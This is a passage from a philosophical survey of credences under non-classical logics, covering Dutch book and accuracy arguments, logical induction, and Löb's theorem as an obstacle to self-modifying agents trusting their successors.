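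Half-truths also cause trouble for conditionalization. Suppose an agent is certain that A is half-true, so it has credence ½ in A and ½ in "A and not-A". If it learns A and updates by the usual formula, it divides ½ by ½ and becomes certain of "A and not-A". But no valuation gives this sentence a value above ½, so the agent is now incoherent. Williams proposes multiplying the weight of each valuation by the value it gives the evidence, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. This rule always gives coherent credences, and it agrees with the usual formula in classical logic and in logics with gaps or gluts. But in this example, learning A oddly leaves the agent's credence in A at ½.

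Negri (2018), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, represents gaps differently, by giving each sentence a pair of numbers, the probability that it is true and the probability that it is false. The two may add up to less than 1. Suppose an event happens if a fair die lands on 2 or 4, fails to happen if it lands on 5, and is uncertain otherwise. Its partial probability is (1/3, 1/6), which leaves 1/2 for the uncertain cases. Negation swaps the two numbers. Negri defines partial bets and proves a counterpart of the classical Dutch book theorem for them.

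One pair counts as higher than another only if its first number is at least as large and its second is no larger. We therefore cannot rank the die event against an ordinary event with probability (1/2, 1/2), because the ordinary event is more likely to be true and also more likely to be false. An agent that has to choose between bets on the two events would need another rule.

### Credences about quantum systems

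In quantum logic, a ticket can pay any fraction of a dollar. Physicists use the Born rule to calculate the probability of a measurement result from the state of a system. If an arrow of length 1 represents the state, the probability of a proposition is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the line or plane that represents the proposition. Steeger treats each arrow as a valuation and proves that, for systems with finitely many dimensions, the coherent credences are exactly the Born-rule probabilities, including the weighted averages for an agent who is unsure of the state.

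Putnam's spin-half example shows how much this changes. Suppose an agent is certain of p, so the state is a diagonal arrow. The arrow's shadows on the horizontal line for q and the vertical line for r each have a squared length of ½, so the agent has credence ½ in each sentence. It has credence 1 in "p and (q or r)" but 0 in "(p and q) or (p and r)". In classical logic, these sentences are equivalent, so anyone with different credences in them would be open to a Dutch book. The agent also violates the third condition on Paris's list, because its credences in p and q add up to 1.5, while its credences in "p or q" and "p and q" add up to 1.

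The theorem assumes that someone who knew the exact state would have Born-rule credences, and shows that everyone else's coherent credences are mixtures of these. It therefore does not derive the Born rule from betting alone. The assumption is easy to accept if the propositions are about measurement results. Steeger also applies the argument to properties that particles have before anyone measures them, using an imaginary bookmaker who has perfect knowledge of the system.

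On a traditional view, a particle has a definite value for a quantity only when a measurement would be certain to reveal it. Steeger argues that people who hold this view must either stop using the Born rule to set credences, deny that agents have any credence in many claims about properties, or accept being open to Dutch books. Those who think particles have vague properties, which belong to them to a degree, can avoid all three.

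### Spreading credence over rival logics

An agent that is unsure which logic is right can give some weight to each logic's valuations. Suppose it gives weight 0.45 to (1, 0), 0.45 to (0, 1) and 0.1 to the gap (0, 0). Its credence is then 0.45 in A, 0.45 in not-A and 0.9 in "A or not-A".

The weight of 0.1 is the agent's credence that A has a gap. This can be lower than its credence that classical logic is wrong, because a logic that allows gaps does not require one in every sentence. For example, the agent would have the same weights if it had credence 0.8 in classical logic and 0.2 in the gap logic, and thought that A had an even chance of having a gap if the gap logic is right. With credence 0.8 in classical logic, its credence in "A or not-A" could not coherently be below 0.8.

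Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, study agents who are unsure whether classical or intuitionistic logic is right. They prove that a weighted average of credences that suit one logic and credences that suit the other obeys the intuitionistic version of the probability axioms. On this account, a reasoner with even the slightest doubt about classical logic should use the weaker, intuitionistic theory of probability.

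A small doubt can even reverse the effect of evidence. Suppose a reasoner who is certain of classical logic is about to look at a ball. The reasoner has credence 0.49 that the ball will look red and be red, 0.01 that it will look red without being red, and 0.5 that it will not look red. Its credence in the conditional "if the ball looks red, it is red" is 0.99, because classically only the second case makes the conditional false. When the reasoner sees that the ball looks red, it eliminates the third case, and its credence in the conditional falls to 0.49 / 0.5, or 0.98. Classically, seeing that the ball looks red can never raise this credence.

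Suppose another reasoner has credence 0.95 in classical logic and 0.05 in intuitionistic logic. Given classical logic, its credences match the first reasoner's. Given intuitionistic logic, it has credence 0.1 that the ball looks red and is red, and it puts the other 0.9 on a stage of investigation that leaves open how the ball looks. The conditional does not hold at that stage, because a later stage might show the ball looking red without being red. The reasoner's credence in the conditional is therefore 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.95. After it sees that the ball looks red, its credence rises to 0.98, by the same calculation restricted to the cases in which the ball looks red.

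Jehle and Weatherson use this effect to defend the view that people can learn from how things look without first having a reason to trust their eyesight. The effect is real, but it depends on giving intuitionistic logic some credence and on thinking that the conditional is unlikely if that logic is right.

All these averages assume that a sentence makes the same claim in each of the rival logics. If "not" means one thing to a classical logician and another to an intuitionist, as the change-of-subject objection implies, then 0.9 is an average of credences in two different claims. *Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) models doubts about meaning by letting the meaning of a simple sentence vary from one possible state of the world to another. A reasoner could extend this model to words like "not" and "or", and then treat its doubt about "A or not-A" as doubt about which claim the words express.

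### What a reasoner unsure of logic can treat as possible

*Rational Illogicality* (Williams 2018) describes two people who disagree about the liar sentence, L. Ada gives up classical logic and has credence 0 in "L or not-L". Beth keeps classical logic, restricts the rules for "true" and has credence 1. Suppose you think one of them is right but can't tell which, so your credence is ½. Ada and Beth both think that logic determines which credences are rational, so they agree that yours is irrational. If you also think that logic determines this, you have to agree with them that your own credence is irrational.

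Williams thinks that ½ is a sensible credence and that Ada and Beth are wrong about rationality. On his account, credences should be a weighted average over the possibilities that the reasoner has not ruled out, whether or not they obey the correct logic. Your credence meets this standard because you treat both Ada's and Beth's views as possible.

This standard still rules out some credences. Sally has read alleged counterexamples to modus ponens and has credence 0.8 that the rule is valid. She is certain of A and becomes certain of "if A then C", but her credence in C stays at 0.5. C is true in every possibility where modus ponens holds, so her credence in C should be at least 0.8. A norm that applied only to people who already recognized the rule as valid would not explain her mistake.

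Which credences are coherent depends on which valuations (assignments of 0s and 1s to sentences) a reasoner may treat as possible. The coherent credences form the convex hull of these valuations, which is the set of their weighted averages, so adding a valuation can enlarge the set but never shrink it. If a reasoner treated every valuation as possible, including those on which "A and B" is true and A is not, all credences between 0 and 1 would be coherent.

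Garancini (2024), in *Experiment-driven rationalism*, compares several views about how far ideal reasoners could disagree about logic. David Chalmers holds that the possibilities open to an ideal reasoner all obey logic, so ideal reasoners would never disagree about logic. Mark Jago allows rational disagreement but excludes scenarios that violate our most basic expectations, such as explicit contradictions or the denial that 0 is 0 and not 1. Garancini objects that Priest accepts explicit contradictions and Hartry Field has argued that all mathematical sentences are false, yet neither seems to be reasoning badly. Williamson thinks that people could in principle rationally defend any view about logic. Jared Warren thinks that the rules of a language limit what its speakers can treat as possible, but that nothing limits which language a community might adopt.

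Garancini holds that we can treat any logic we understand as possible, but that human biology limits what we can understand. His evidence includes FOXP2, a gene whose mutations severely impair people's ability to speak and to understand speech. This may be right about people, but it is little help in describing an ideal reasoner, which need not share our biology. A more practical rule would include the valuations of every logic the reasoner has some reason to take seriously. The reasoner would then have to enlarge the set of valuations when someone proposed a new logic, and conditionalization would not determine how much weight to give the additions.

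An agent can count a valuation as possible and still give it no weight. For example, an agent that admits gaps can coherently have credence ½ in A and ½ in not-A. But if it buys both tickets, it breaks even on the classical valuations and loses a dollar on the gap, so it could lose but not win. A stricter test, called strict coherence, requires that any bets that could lose could also win. Flaminio (2021), in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*, proves for one logic with infinitely many values that strictly coherent credences lie inside the hull and never on its edge. By this test, an agent that admits gaps must give them some weight.

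### Accuracy instead of money

Some philosophers doubt that losing bets shows anything about whether beliefs are rational. The philosopher James Joyce instead defended the classical axioms by measuring how far credences are from the truth. One common measure is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of the sentence it is about.

Credences of 0.3 in A and 0.3 in not-A get a score of 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, on either classical valuation. Credences of ½ and ½ get 0.5 on both. Lower scores are better, so the second pair is more accurate whichever sentence is true. On the gap valuation, however, the first pair gets 0.18 and the second still gets 0.5. Williams extends Joyce's argument to other logics in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* and reaches the same conclusion as the betting theorem: a rational agent's credences should be weighted averages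 of valuations. *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls*, a 2016 note, summarizes the geometry that the two arguments share.

Neither argument can show which valuations to use. Dethier points out in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic* that the argument for the classical axioms must assume that an all-knowing agent's credences would be classically consistent, and argues that a concern for accuracy cannot justify this assumption. Someone who accepts gaps and someone who rejects them can both value accuracy and still disagree about the agent with credences of 0.3 and 0.3.

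### Sentences about the agent's own credences

Every argument so far assumes that an agent's credences are definite numbers. Let M be the sentence "the agent's credence in M is below ½", and suppose the agent always knows its own credences.

1. If its credence in M is at least ½, it knows that M is false, so its credence should be 0.
2. If its credence in M is below ½, it knows that M is true, so its credence should be 1.
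3. Its credence is either at least ½ or below ½, so whatever it is, it should be something else.

In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) argues that paradoxes about belief and credence show that some very plausible principles of rationality are inconsistent in classical logic. We can keep the principles if classical logic fails for some statements about what an agent believes. For M, we could then refuse to assume line 3's "either at least ½ or below ½". Caie argues that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should also accept that it fails for these statements about belief, since we should prefer descriptions of an agent that make it as rational as possible.

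He also rejects the usual view that a gap calls for some definite attitude, such as credence 0, because that view brings the paradoxes back. He thinks a rational agent's beliefs should mirror the paradox. If the liar sentence is neither true nor false, then "the agent believes the liar sentence" should also be neither true nor false.

This is a much larger revision than adding a valuation, because the betting theorem applies only to agents with a definite price for every ticket. Caie grants that his view may not fit theories on which each belief is a separate mental state. It fits better with theories on which a whole mind represents a range of possibilities and "she believes that p" describes that range. A program that stores a number for each sentence seems to fit the first kind of theory. For such a program, it may be easier to give up the assumption that it always knows its own credences,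 which lines 1 and 2 both need.

### What a ticket on a gap should pay

Even without these paradoxes, the theorem does not determine what credence a gappy or glutty sentence deserves. We made credences of 0.3 and 0.3 coherent by deciding that a ticket on a gappy sentence pays nothing. Williams describes this as a choice about the credence an all-knowing agent would have. On the accounts in the table, that credence is 0 for gaps, 1 for gluts and ½ for half-truths. But Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who accepts the gap logic, thinks gaps give no guidance about what to believe.

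A bookmaker might also refuse to take bets on gappy sentences. Steeger counts a set of bets as a Dutch book if it loses on every valuation that gives all the sentences involved a value. If a gap leaves both A and not-A without a value, only the valuations (1, 0) and (0, 1) count, and the agent with credences of 0.3 and 0.3 is again open to a Dutch book. The same logic can therefore support different rules for credences, depending on how we settle the bets.

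Bets and accuracy can also conflict. Suppose an all-knowing agent would have credence ½ in a half-true sentence, but bookmakers pay nothing on such a sentence. An agent might be right to have credence ½ in "A and not-A" and still be certain to lose money by buying a $1 ticket on it for 50 cents. Williams notes that the conflict disappears if the payment always matches the all-knowing agent's credence, but finds it unclear which should determine the other.

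With half-truths, it is also less clear that an agent's credence in A is its fair price for a bet on A. The agent's expected payment depends both on how likely it thinks A is to be true and on how likely it thinks A is to be half-true. An agent with a credence of ½ could be certain that A is half-true, or could think A is equally likely to be true or false, and the credence alone isn't enough to tell which.

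### The logic of the proof

The theorem applies to non-classical logics, but its proof uses a classical metatheory. Williams raises this problem for the accuracy argument, whose proof shows that more accurate credences exist without providing a way to find them. Someone who takes intuitionistic mathematics seriously might have credences that fail the test, but no proof by her own standards that anything is wrong with them.

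The problem is less serious in simple cases. If there are finitely many sentences and valuations, and all the numbers are fractions, a computer can find either weights on the valuations that produce the agent's credences or bets that guarantee the agent a loss. An intuitionist can accept the result because it can be checked by arithmetic. A paraconsistent logician can accept it too, unless she thinks a bet might be both paid and not paid. With infinitely many valuations, there may be no such calculation.

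Williams replies that someone can be irrational without being able to discover it, because credences with the wrong structure will not work with the usual tools for handling uncertainty. This is a reasonable answer for someone assessing a reasoner from outside, but it does not help a reasoner that is deciding whether to change its own credences and does not accept the proof that it should.

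## What logical induction relaxes and what it keeps

Testing whether credences are coherent requires working out which valuations are possible. For sentences of arithmetic, this can take far longer than anyone has, even for a reasoner with no doubts about classical logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure of a theorem it has not yet proved and still meet a weaker version of the no-Dutch-book test. The paper drops logical omniscience, which the expected-utility maximizer is assumed to have, but keeps classical valuations. We can therefore use its construction to check how much of the theory depends on classical logic.

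### Why coherence requires omniscience

Let S be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If S is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must have credence 1 in it. If S is false, the reasoner must have credence 0. Someone who has not computed the digit and has credence 0.1 is incoherent either way.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that a bookmaker can exploit such a person by knowing just one logical fact that the person does not. A bookmaker who has computed that the digit is not a 7 can sell the person a ticket on S for 10 cents, although the ticket is worthless on every valuation that fits the axioms.

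I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out what coherence requires of probabilities assigned directly to sentences. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a reasoner need not respect an entailment before proving it, and Paul Christiano developed a similar idea in 2014. Their approach leaves open what the credences should be before the proof is found. Daniel Garber hoped in 1983 that a solution would also explain how long-known facts can support a new theory, as the orbit of Mercury supported Einstein's. Eells found flaws in both Hacking's and Garber's proposals in 1990. In 2012 Abram Demski described a program whose credences become coherent in the limit. Logical induction adds guarantees about how the credences behave as they approach that limit.

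### Theorems, prices and traders

A logical inductor works alongside a deductive process, a program that adds sentences to a list each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor is designed to assign sensible credences to sentences long before the process lists them.

Each day the inductor sets a price for every sentence, and that price is the inductor's credence in the sentence. Anyone can buy or sell tickets at that price, and each ticket pays one dollar if the sentence is true.

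The customers are programs, which the paper calls traders. On day n, a trader outputs a rule that sets how many tickets to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader must produce the rule within a number of steps given by some polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³, a common standard of efficiency in computer science. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in the prices causes only a tiny change in the order.

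A trader does not need to understand the sentences it trades. One simple trader compares the prices of A and not-not-A, buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one. It makes money from any lasting difference, whatever A means.

To judge how a trader is doing, we need to value tickets on sentences that the process has not settled. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every valuation that fits the list so far. Each valuation makes every simple sentence true or false, and classical truth tables determine the rest. Sentences that begin with "every" or "some" count as simple, so a valuation can make "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false. An omniscient reasoner would exclude this valuation from the start, but an inductor excludes it only when the process outputs a theorem that connects the two sentences.

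A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. A trader exploits the prices if its possible net worths, over every day and every valuation that fits that day's list, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the process outputs this sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one ticket a day never risks more than $5. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for tickets worth $1,000, and its winnings keep growing, so these prices fail the test.

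A trader can also profit from sentences that the process will never settle. Suppose the axioms entail "A or B" but do not prove or refute either one alone. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the process outputs "A or B", every remaining valuation makes at least one of them true, so the tickets are together worth at least $10.

This test is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, because an inductor may lose some money to a trader as long as the losses do not grow without limit. If we set all of an inductor's prices to zero on day 23 and left its prices on other days the same, it would still be a logical inductor. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that its credences are good on any particular day.

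### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that is one. On day n it does the following.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. To make the list, it pairs every program with every polynomial and runs each program only for the number of steps that its polynomial allows.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks any order that could take a copy over its budget on a valuation that still fits the list.
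3. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b). With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2 to the power −n dollars that day, on any valuation.

The gains allowed by step 4 add up to less than a dollar over all time. If some trader exploited the inductor, one of its copies would too. The combined trader would then have unlimited winnings, because the other copies could lose at most $2 in total. This contradicts step 4, so no trader exploits the inductor.

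The search in step 4 always succeeds. If we raise each price by the number of tickets the combined trader would buy and lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1, some set of prices will stay the same. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees this because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that already cost a dollar and sells only tickets whose price is already zero. A ticket pays between zero and a dollar, so neither trade can make a profit. The program tries fractions one after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

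This search is extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical ideal that inspired more practical methods.

### A digit of pi and a sentence about its own price

Suppose that on each day n, a logical inductor prices the claim that a certain distant digit of pi is a 7, and that the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. Suppose also that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that a ticket on a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. If the inductor priced each claim at 5 cents, a trader could buy a hundred tickets for $5 and collect about $10, waiting for earlier tickets to pay out or fail before buying more. If the price were 15 cents, a trader could sell a hundred tickets for $15 and pay out about $10. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents. When the deductive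 process reaches a digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1.

The theorem behind this example requires that no efficient rule, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, can pick out an infinite series of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the digits of pi meet this condition. If such a rule existed, traders would use it and the prices would adjust to match.

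For the second example, let M be the sentence "the price of M on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, M is true and traders profit by buying. If the price is 60 cents, M is false and they profit by selling. A trader that bought one ticket at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would profit at every price, but the continuity condition excludes this trader. A permitted trader might buy one ticket at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents and trade proportionally less in between, so that it trades nothing at 50 cents. The paper proves that the price of M on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the 50 cents in M is replaced with 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents.

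M is still either true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and find out which. The price is so close to 50 cents that the traders cannot exploit the difference.

A similar sentence came up with Caie's view that classical logic fails for some claims about an agent's beliefs. The contradiction there depended on the agent always knowing its own credences, but an inductor knows its prices only approximately. If a price is inside or outside a given range by at least a small margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain which it is. The margin shrinks over time but never disappears, and the price of M stays within it. The inductor can keep classical logic because it gives up exact knowledge of its own credences.

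### What an inductor is guaranteed to learn

The main theorems assume that the axioms are consistent. One of them is that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price didn't, it would keep moving back and forth, perhaps from below 40 cents to above 60, and a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

These limits are coherent because they are a weighted average of the valuations that satisfy the axioms, as the convex-hull theorem requires. Every theorem therefore has a limit of 1, and every refutable sentence has a limit of 0.

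If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards zero instead, a trader could buy one ticket for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would spend at most a dollar and collect an unlimited number of tickets. The deductive process never refutes the sentence, so all the tickets pay on some valuation the process hasn't ruled out.

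An inductor learns patterns in the theorems before it has their proofs. This makes it better than a much simpler program that gives every sentence credence 0 until a proof turns up, though that program also gets the theorems right in the limit. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, one a day. The inductor's price on day n for the nth theorem approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though there is no proof that it always does. We can still prove it for any particular input by running the program. The inductor learns to give each of these results a price near 1 long before the program finishes. It also learns to give "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" prices that add up to about 1, even when it cannot determine which is true.

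No program can compute a limit on how long this learning takes. If one could calculate a day by which an inductor must assign any given theorem a probability close to 1, we could use it to decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible. A user can therefore rely on an inductor to learn a pattern eventually, but can't tell whether it has done so yet.

An inductor also learns to trust its future credences. Its credence in a sentence approaches the credence it expects to have on a later day, so it does not expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Roughly speaking, its present credence in A, conditional on its later credence in A being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if its unconditional credence in A is now low.

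The exact theorem replaces "above 0.95" with a condition that applies gradually as the later credence passes that level. A sharp cutoff would make the claim false. For example, consider a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's later credence in it is below 0.5. Given that the later credence will be 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to comparable self-trust for agents that act only on proofs.

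An inductor's beliefs about a theory's consistency depend on whether the claim limits proof length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. The same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including stronger theories such as standard set theory. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1, even when the shortest contradiction is too long to find by then. But Peano Arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the claim that it has no proof of a contradiction of any length, so an inductor based on Peano Arithmetic gives that claim a price whose limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

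### What a computable reasoner must give up

Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's credence in "every number has property F" should approach 1 as the reasoner confirms F for each number in turn. Under this requirement, a reasoner who accepts every bounded claim of consistency should become certain of the general one.

Garrabrant and colleagues list this requirement among seventeen that people have proposed for reasoning about logic. They point out that no reasoner can meet it if its credences are computable and coherent in the limit. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can approach credences that satisfy Gaifman's requirement, avoid certainty about anything unproved, and are coherent in even a very weak sense.

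Logical inductors satisfy the first twelve requirements on the list and fail the thirteenth, Gaifman's. I think this is the right one to give up, because a reasoner that no program can approximate is a poor guide for designing agents. Logical inductors are also inefficient, and they have no way to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision.

It is less clear how well an inductor handles impossible suppositions. In 1993, mathematicians could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Once the theorem had a proof, classical logic implied that everything would follow. An inductor might give sensible answers before the deductive process reaches the proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved that it will.

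### Where two inductors can disagree

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the theorems do not determine where between 0 and 1 an inductor's credence in it should end up. Two inductors with the same axioms could converge to different credences in "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", perhaps because their programs list the traders in a different order, and both would still meet the standard of logical induction.

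Demski remarks that two inductors need not trust each other on undecidable sentences, even if one has run for much longer. He thinks they come to trust each other on matters where they get enough feedback, though he relies on an unpublished theorem. He also points out that an inductor trusts its future credences as its program defines them, but not necessarily what its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the calculation.

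Levine suggests in his 2026 survey that agents could use logical induction to predict one another. FairBot either finds a proof that the other player will cooperate or does not, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need a credence in "it will cooperate" before any proof is available. It could use a logical inductor's price as that credence. If the other program halts, running it settles the question, so the lasting disagreements that Demski describes should not arise for that sentence. They could arise if the agents' decisions depended on whether some program runs forever and their axioms did not settle this.

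### The parts that evidence cannot change

An inductor can doubt almost any sentence of arithmetic that it has not proved, but its credence in "A or not-A" must approach 1 for every A. Every valuation it uses to judge the traders makes that sentence true, so a trader can profit by buying it whenever its price is below a dollar. The inductor can also put a price on "intuitionistic logic proves B", as it can on any claim about what a program will do, but these prices don't affect which valuations it uses.

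The axioms are fixed in a different way. Once the process outputs a sentence, valuations that make it false are permanently excluded, whatever happens in the market. An inductor can add a sentence B as an axiom, because conditioning its prices on B produces an inductor for the old axioms together with B, but it has no corresponding way to remove an axiom.

Other parts of the design are easier to change. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would also work with a stricter limit on the traders' computing time, though the resulting inductor would learn less. The method's basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image instead of numbers. The method needs only basic sentences that are true or false, Boolean combinations of them, and a process that asserts some of these combinations.

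### If the axioms contradict each other

The paper proves its main theorems only for consistent axioms. If the axioms are inconsistent, its definitions imply that every sequence of prices passes the test, including one that keeps every price at 50 cents forever. Once the process has output both A and not-A, no valuation fits the list, so a trader has no possible net worths from then on. Only the earlier days count, and because there are finitely many of them, no trader's winnings are unlimited.

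This is the counterpart of explosion. The definition would no longer require anything of an inductor, so the inductor would not have to believe everything. The algorithm would also fail on the day the contradiction appeared, because it calculates the budgets from the remaining valuations and there would be none. Until then, it would behave exactly as if consistent axioms had produced the same list.

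A designer could reduce this risk by starting with an inductor whose process outputs only truths of logic and conditioning its prices on the axioms of Peano Arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the conditional prices form an inductor for Peano Arithmetic. If some of the axioms turned out to conflict, the unconditional price of their conjunction would fall to 0. The reasoner could notice this and stop conditioning on one of them. Logical induction would not determine which one to drop, just as logic did not determine which belief to give up when Ann rang from the concert.

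If the reasoner did not stop, it would eventually have to divide by zero. The paper's definition gives every sentence a conditional price of 1 in that case, which amounts to explosion again. This design therefore lets a reasoner revise its axioms if something outside the market determines when and how, but it keeps the classical valuations fixed.

### Replacing the classical valuations

We can also ask what would happen if a designer replaced those valuations. The answers below are my own inferences from the paper's proofs.

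The search for prices would need no change. It already limits the combined trader's gains on every assignment of 0s and 1s to sentences, including assignments with gaps or gluts. The limit also holds if some tickets pay a fraction of a dollar, because a trader gains most from any one ticket when it pays either nothing or the full dollar.

Applying the budgets would require checking which valuations fit the list. For LP and the gap logic, a program can do this with three-valued truth tables. Intuitionistic logic has no finite truth tables, but a program can still do the check because it can decide what follows from what when sentences contain only "not", "and", "or" and "if". The list of traders and their weights do not depend on the logic. An inductor therefore seems possible for each of these logics, as long as its deductive process also uses that logic.

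Such an inductor's prices would still approach limits, because a trader can exploit price swings by buying low and selling high as long as a ticket is never worth less than nothing. Some other trades would stop being safe. With intuitionistic valuations, suppose a trader buys A at 40 cents and sells not-not-A at 60 cents. On a valuation where not-not-A holds and A does not, the trader owes a dollar on the ticket it sold, and the one it bought is worthless. The price of A could therefore stay below the price of not-not-A forever, but it could not stay above it, because buying not-not-A and selling A would still be safe.

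LP would make the biggest difference if the axioms were contradictory. A valuation on which every simple sentence is both true and false makes every compound of them both true and false, so it fits any list, and the inductor would never run out of valuations. If the process output both A and not-A, the prices of both would approach 1, while the price of an unrelated sentence B would stay strictly between 0 and 1.

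But the LP inductor would also learn less from ordinary proofs. After the process output not-A, some valuations would still make A both true and false, and a ticket on A would pay on those. A trader that bought tickets at 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on would keep the price of A from reaching 0. Even "1 + 1 = 3" would keep some credence forever. In the hospital example, the program could not become certain that the vaccine was in fridge 2.

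Priest's default rule, which allows only the valuations with as few contradictions as possible, would restore these conclusions. But when a new contradiction appeared, some valuations the rule had excluded would become possible again. The proof that traders stay within their budgets assumes that this never happens. Using the default rule would therefore require a new proof, and perhaps a new definition of exploitation.

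A reasoner who accepted one of these logics might also question the proofs. Intuitionists reject the usual proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. This is not a serious problem for the algorithm, which needs only approximate fixed points, and constructive proofs show that these exist. It is harder to say how many of the other proofs an intuitionist could accept, because the paper proves many of its guarantees by assuming that they fail and deriving a contradiction.

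A more ambitious designer might include the classical, gap and glut valuations together and hope that the inductor would learn which logic is right. The process could then use only rules that are valid in all these logics. If it never settled a sentence A, the valuations on which A has a gap would remain, and the price of "A or not-A" would end up below 1, at a value that the definition would not determine. Two inductors could give gaps different weights forever, just as they can disagree forever about the consistency of Peano Arithmetic. Evidence about logic of the kind that Priest and Williamson discuss would not settle the matter either, unless the designer added a rule for using it to exclude valuations.

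## Changing the logic so that a machine can trust its own proofs

A logical inductor comes to trust its later credences, but an agent that acts only on proofs has no comparable way to trust its later proofs. The usual logic stops such an agent from making changes to itself that are plainly safe. Some researchers have proposed giving it a different logic that might allow those changes, a more practical motive for revising logic than the ones philosophers usually discuss.

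The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory that includes Peano Arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. So T can prove that its own proofs of A are trustworthy only if it also proves A.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, with "T proves" in place of "is true". Arithmetic can represent sentences and proofs as numbers, so we can construct a sentence K equivalent to "if T proves K, then Santa exists". Suppose T trusts its proofs about Santa, meaning that it proves "if T proves that Santa exists, then Santa exists". The following reasoning is then possible within T.

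1. Suppose T proves K.
2. Then T also proves "T proves K", because T can check any given proof.
3. From K and "T proves K", modus ponens gives "Santa exists". So T proves that Santa exists.
4. So Santa exists. (from 3, by trust)
5. So if T proves K, Santa exists. (from 1 to 4) This is K.
6. Lines 1 to 5 are a proof of K, so T proves K.
7. So Santa exists. (from 5 and 6)

The argument doesn't use "A or not-A", so replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic does not avoid the theorem. If we replace "Santa exists" with "0 = 1", the trust assumption is the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

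### Why an agent rejects its own copy

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out what this means for an agent that builds successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple model of the problem. The agent in this model has a default action and two parts. One part, the suggester, can propose a different action along with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The other part checks the proof and takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid. The design resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

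This agent does at least as well as its default, even if the suggester is unreliable. Whenever it does something else, T proves that the alternative is no worse, and we believe what T proves. Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a faster copy. The agent can inspect the copy's code and prove that the copy will depart from its default only when it has a valid proof in T. But the agent rejects the copy, because to conclude that those departures will do no harm, it would have to prove in T that whatever T proves about them is true. By Löb's theorem, it could do so only if T already proved that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available.

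The agent could accept any particular proof by checking it, but a successor is worth building mainly because it will find proofs its parent has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

Adding the missing trust to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step, where it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way its goal is achieved, so it can wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

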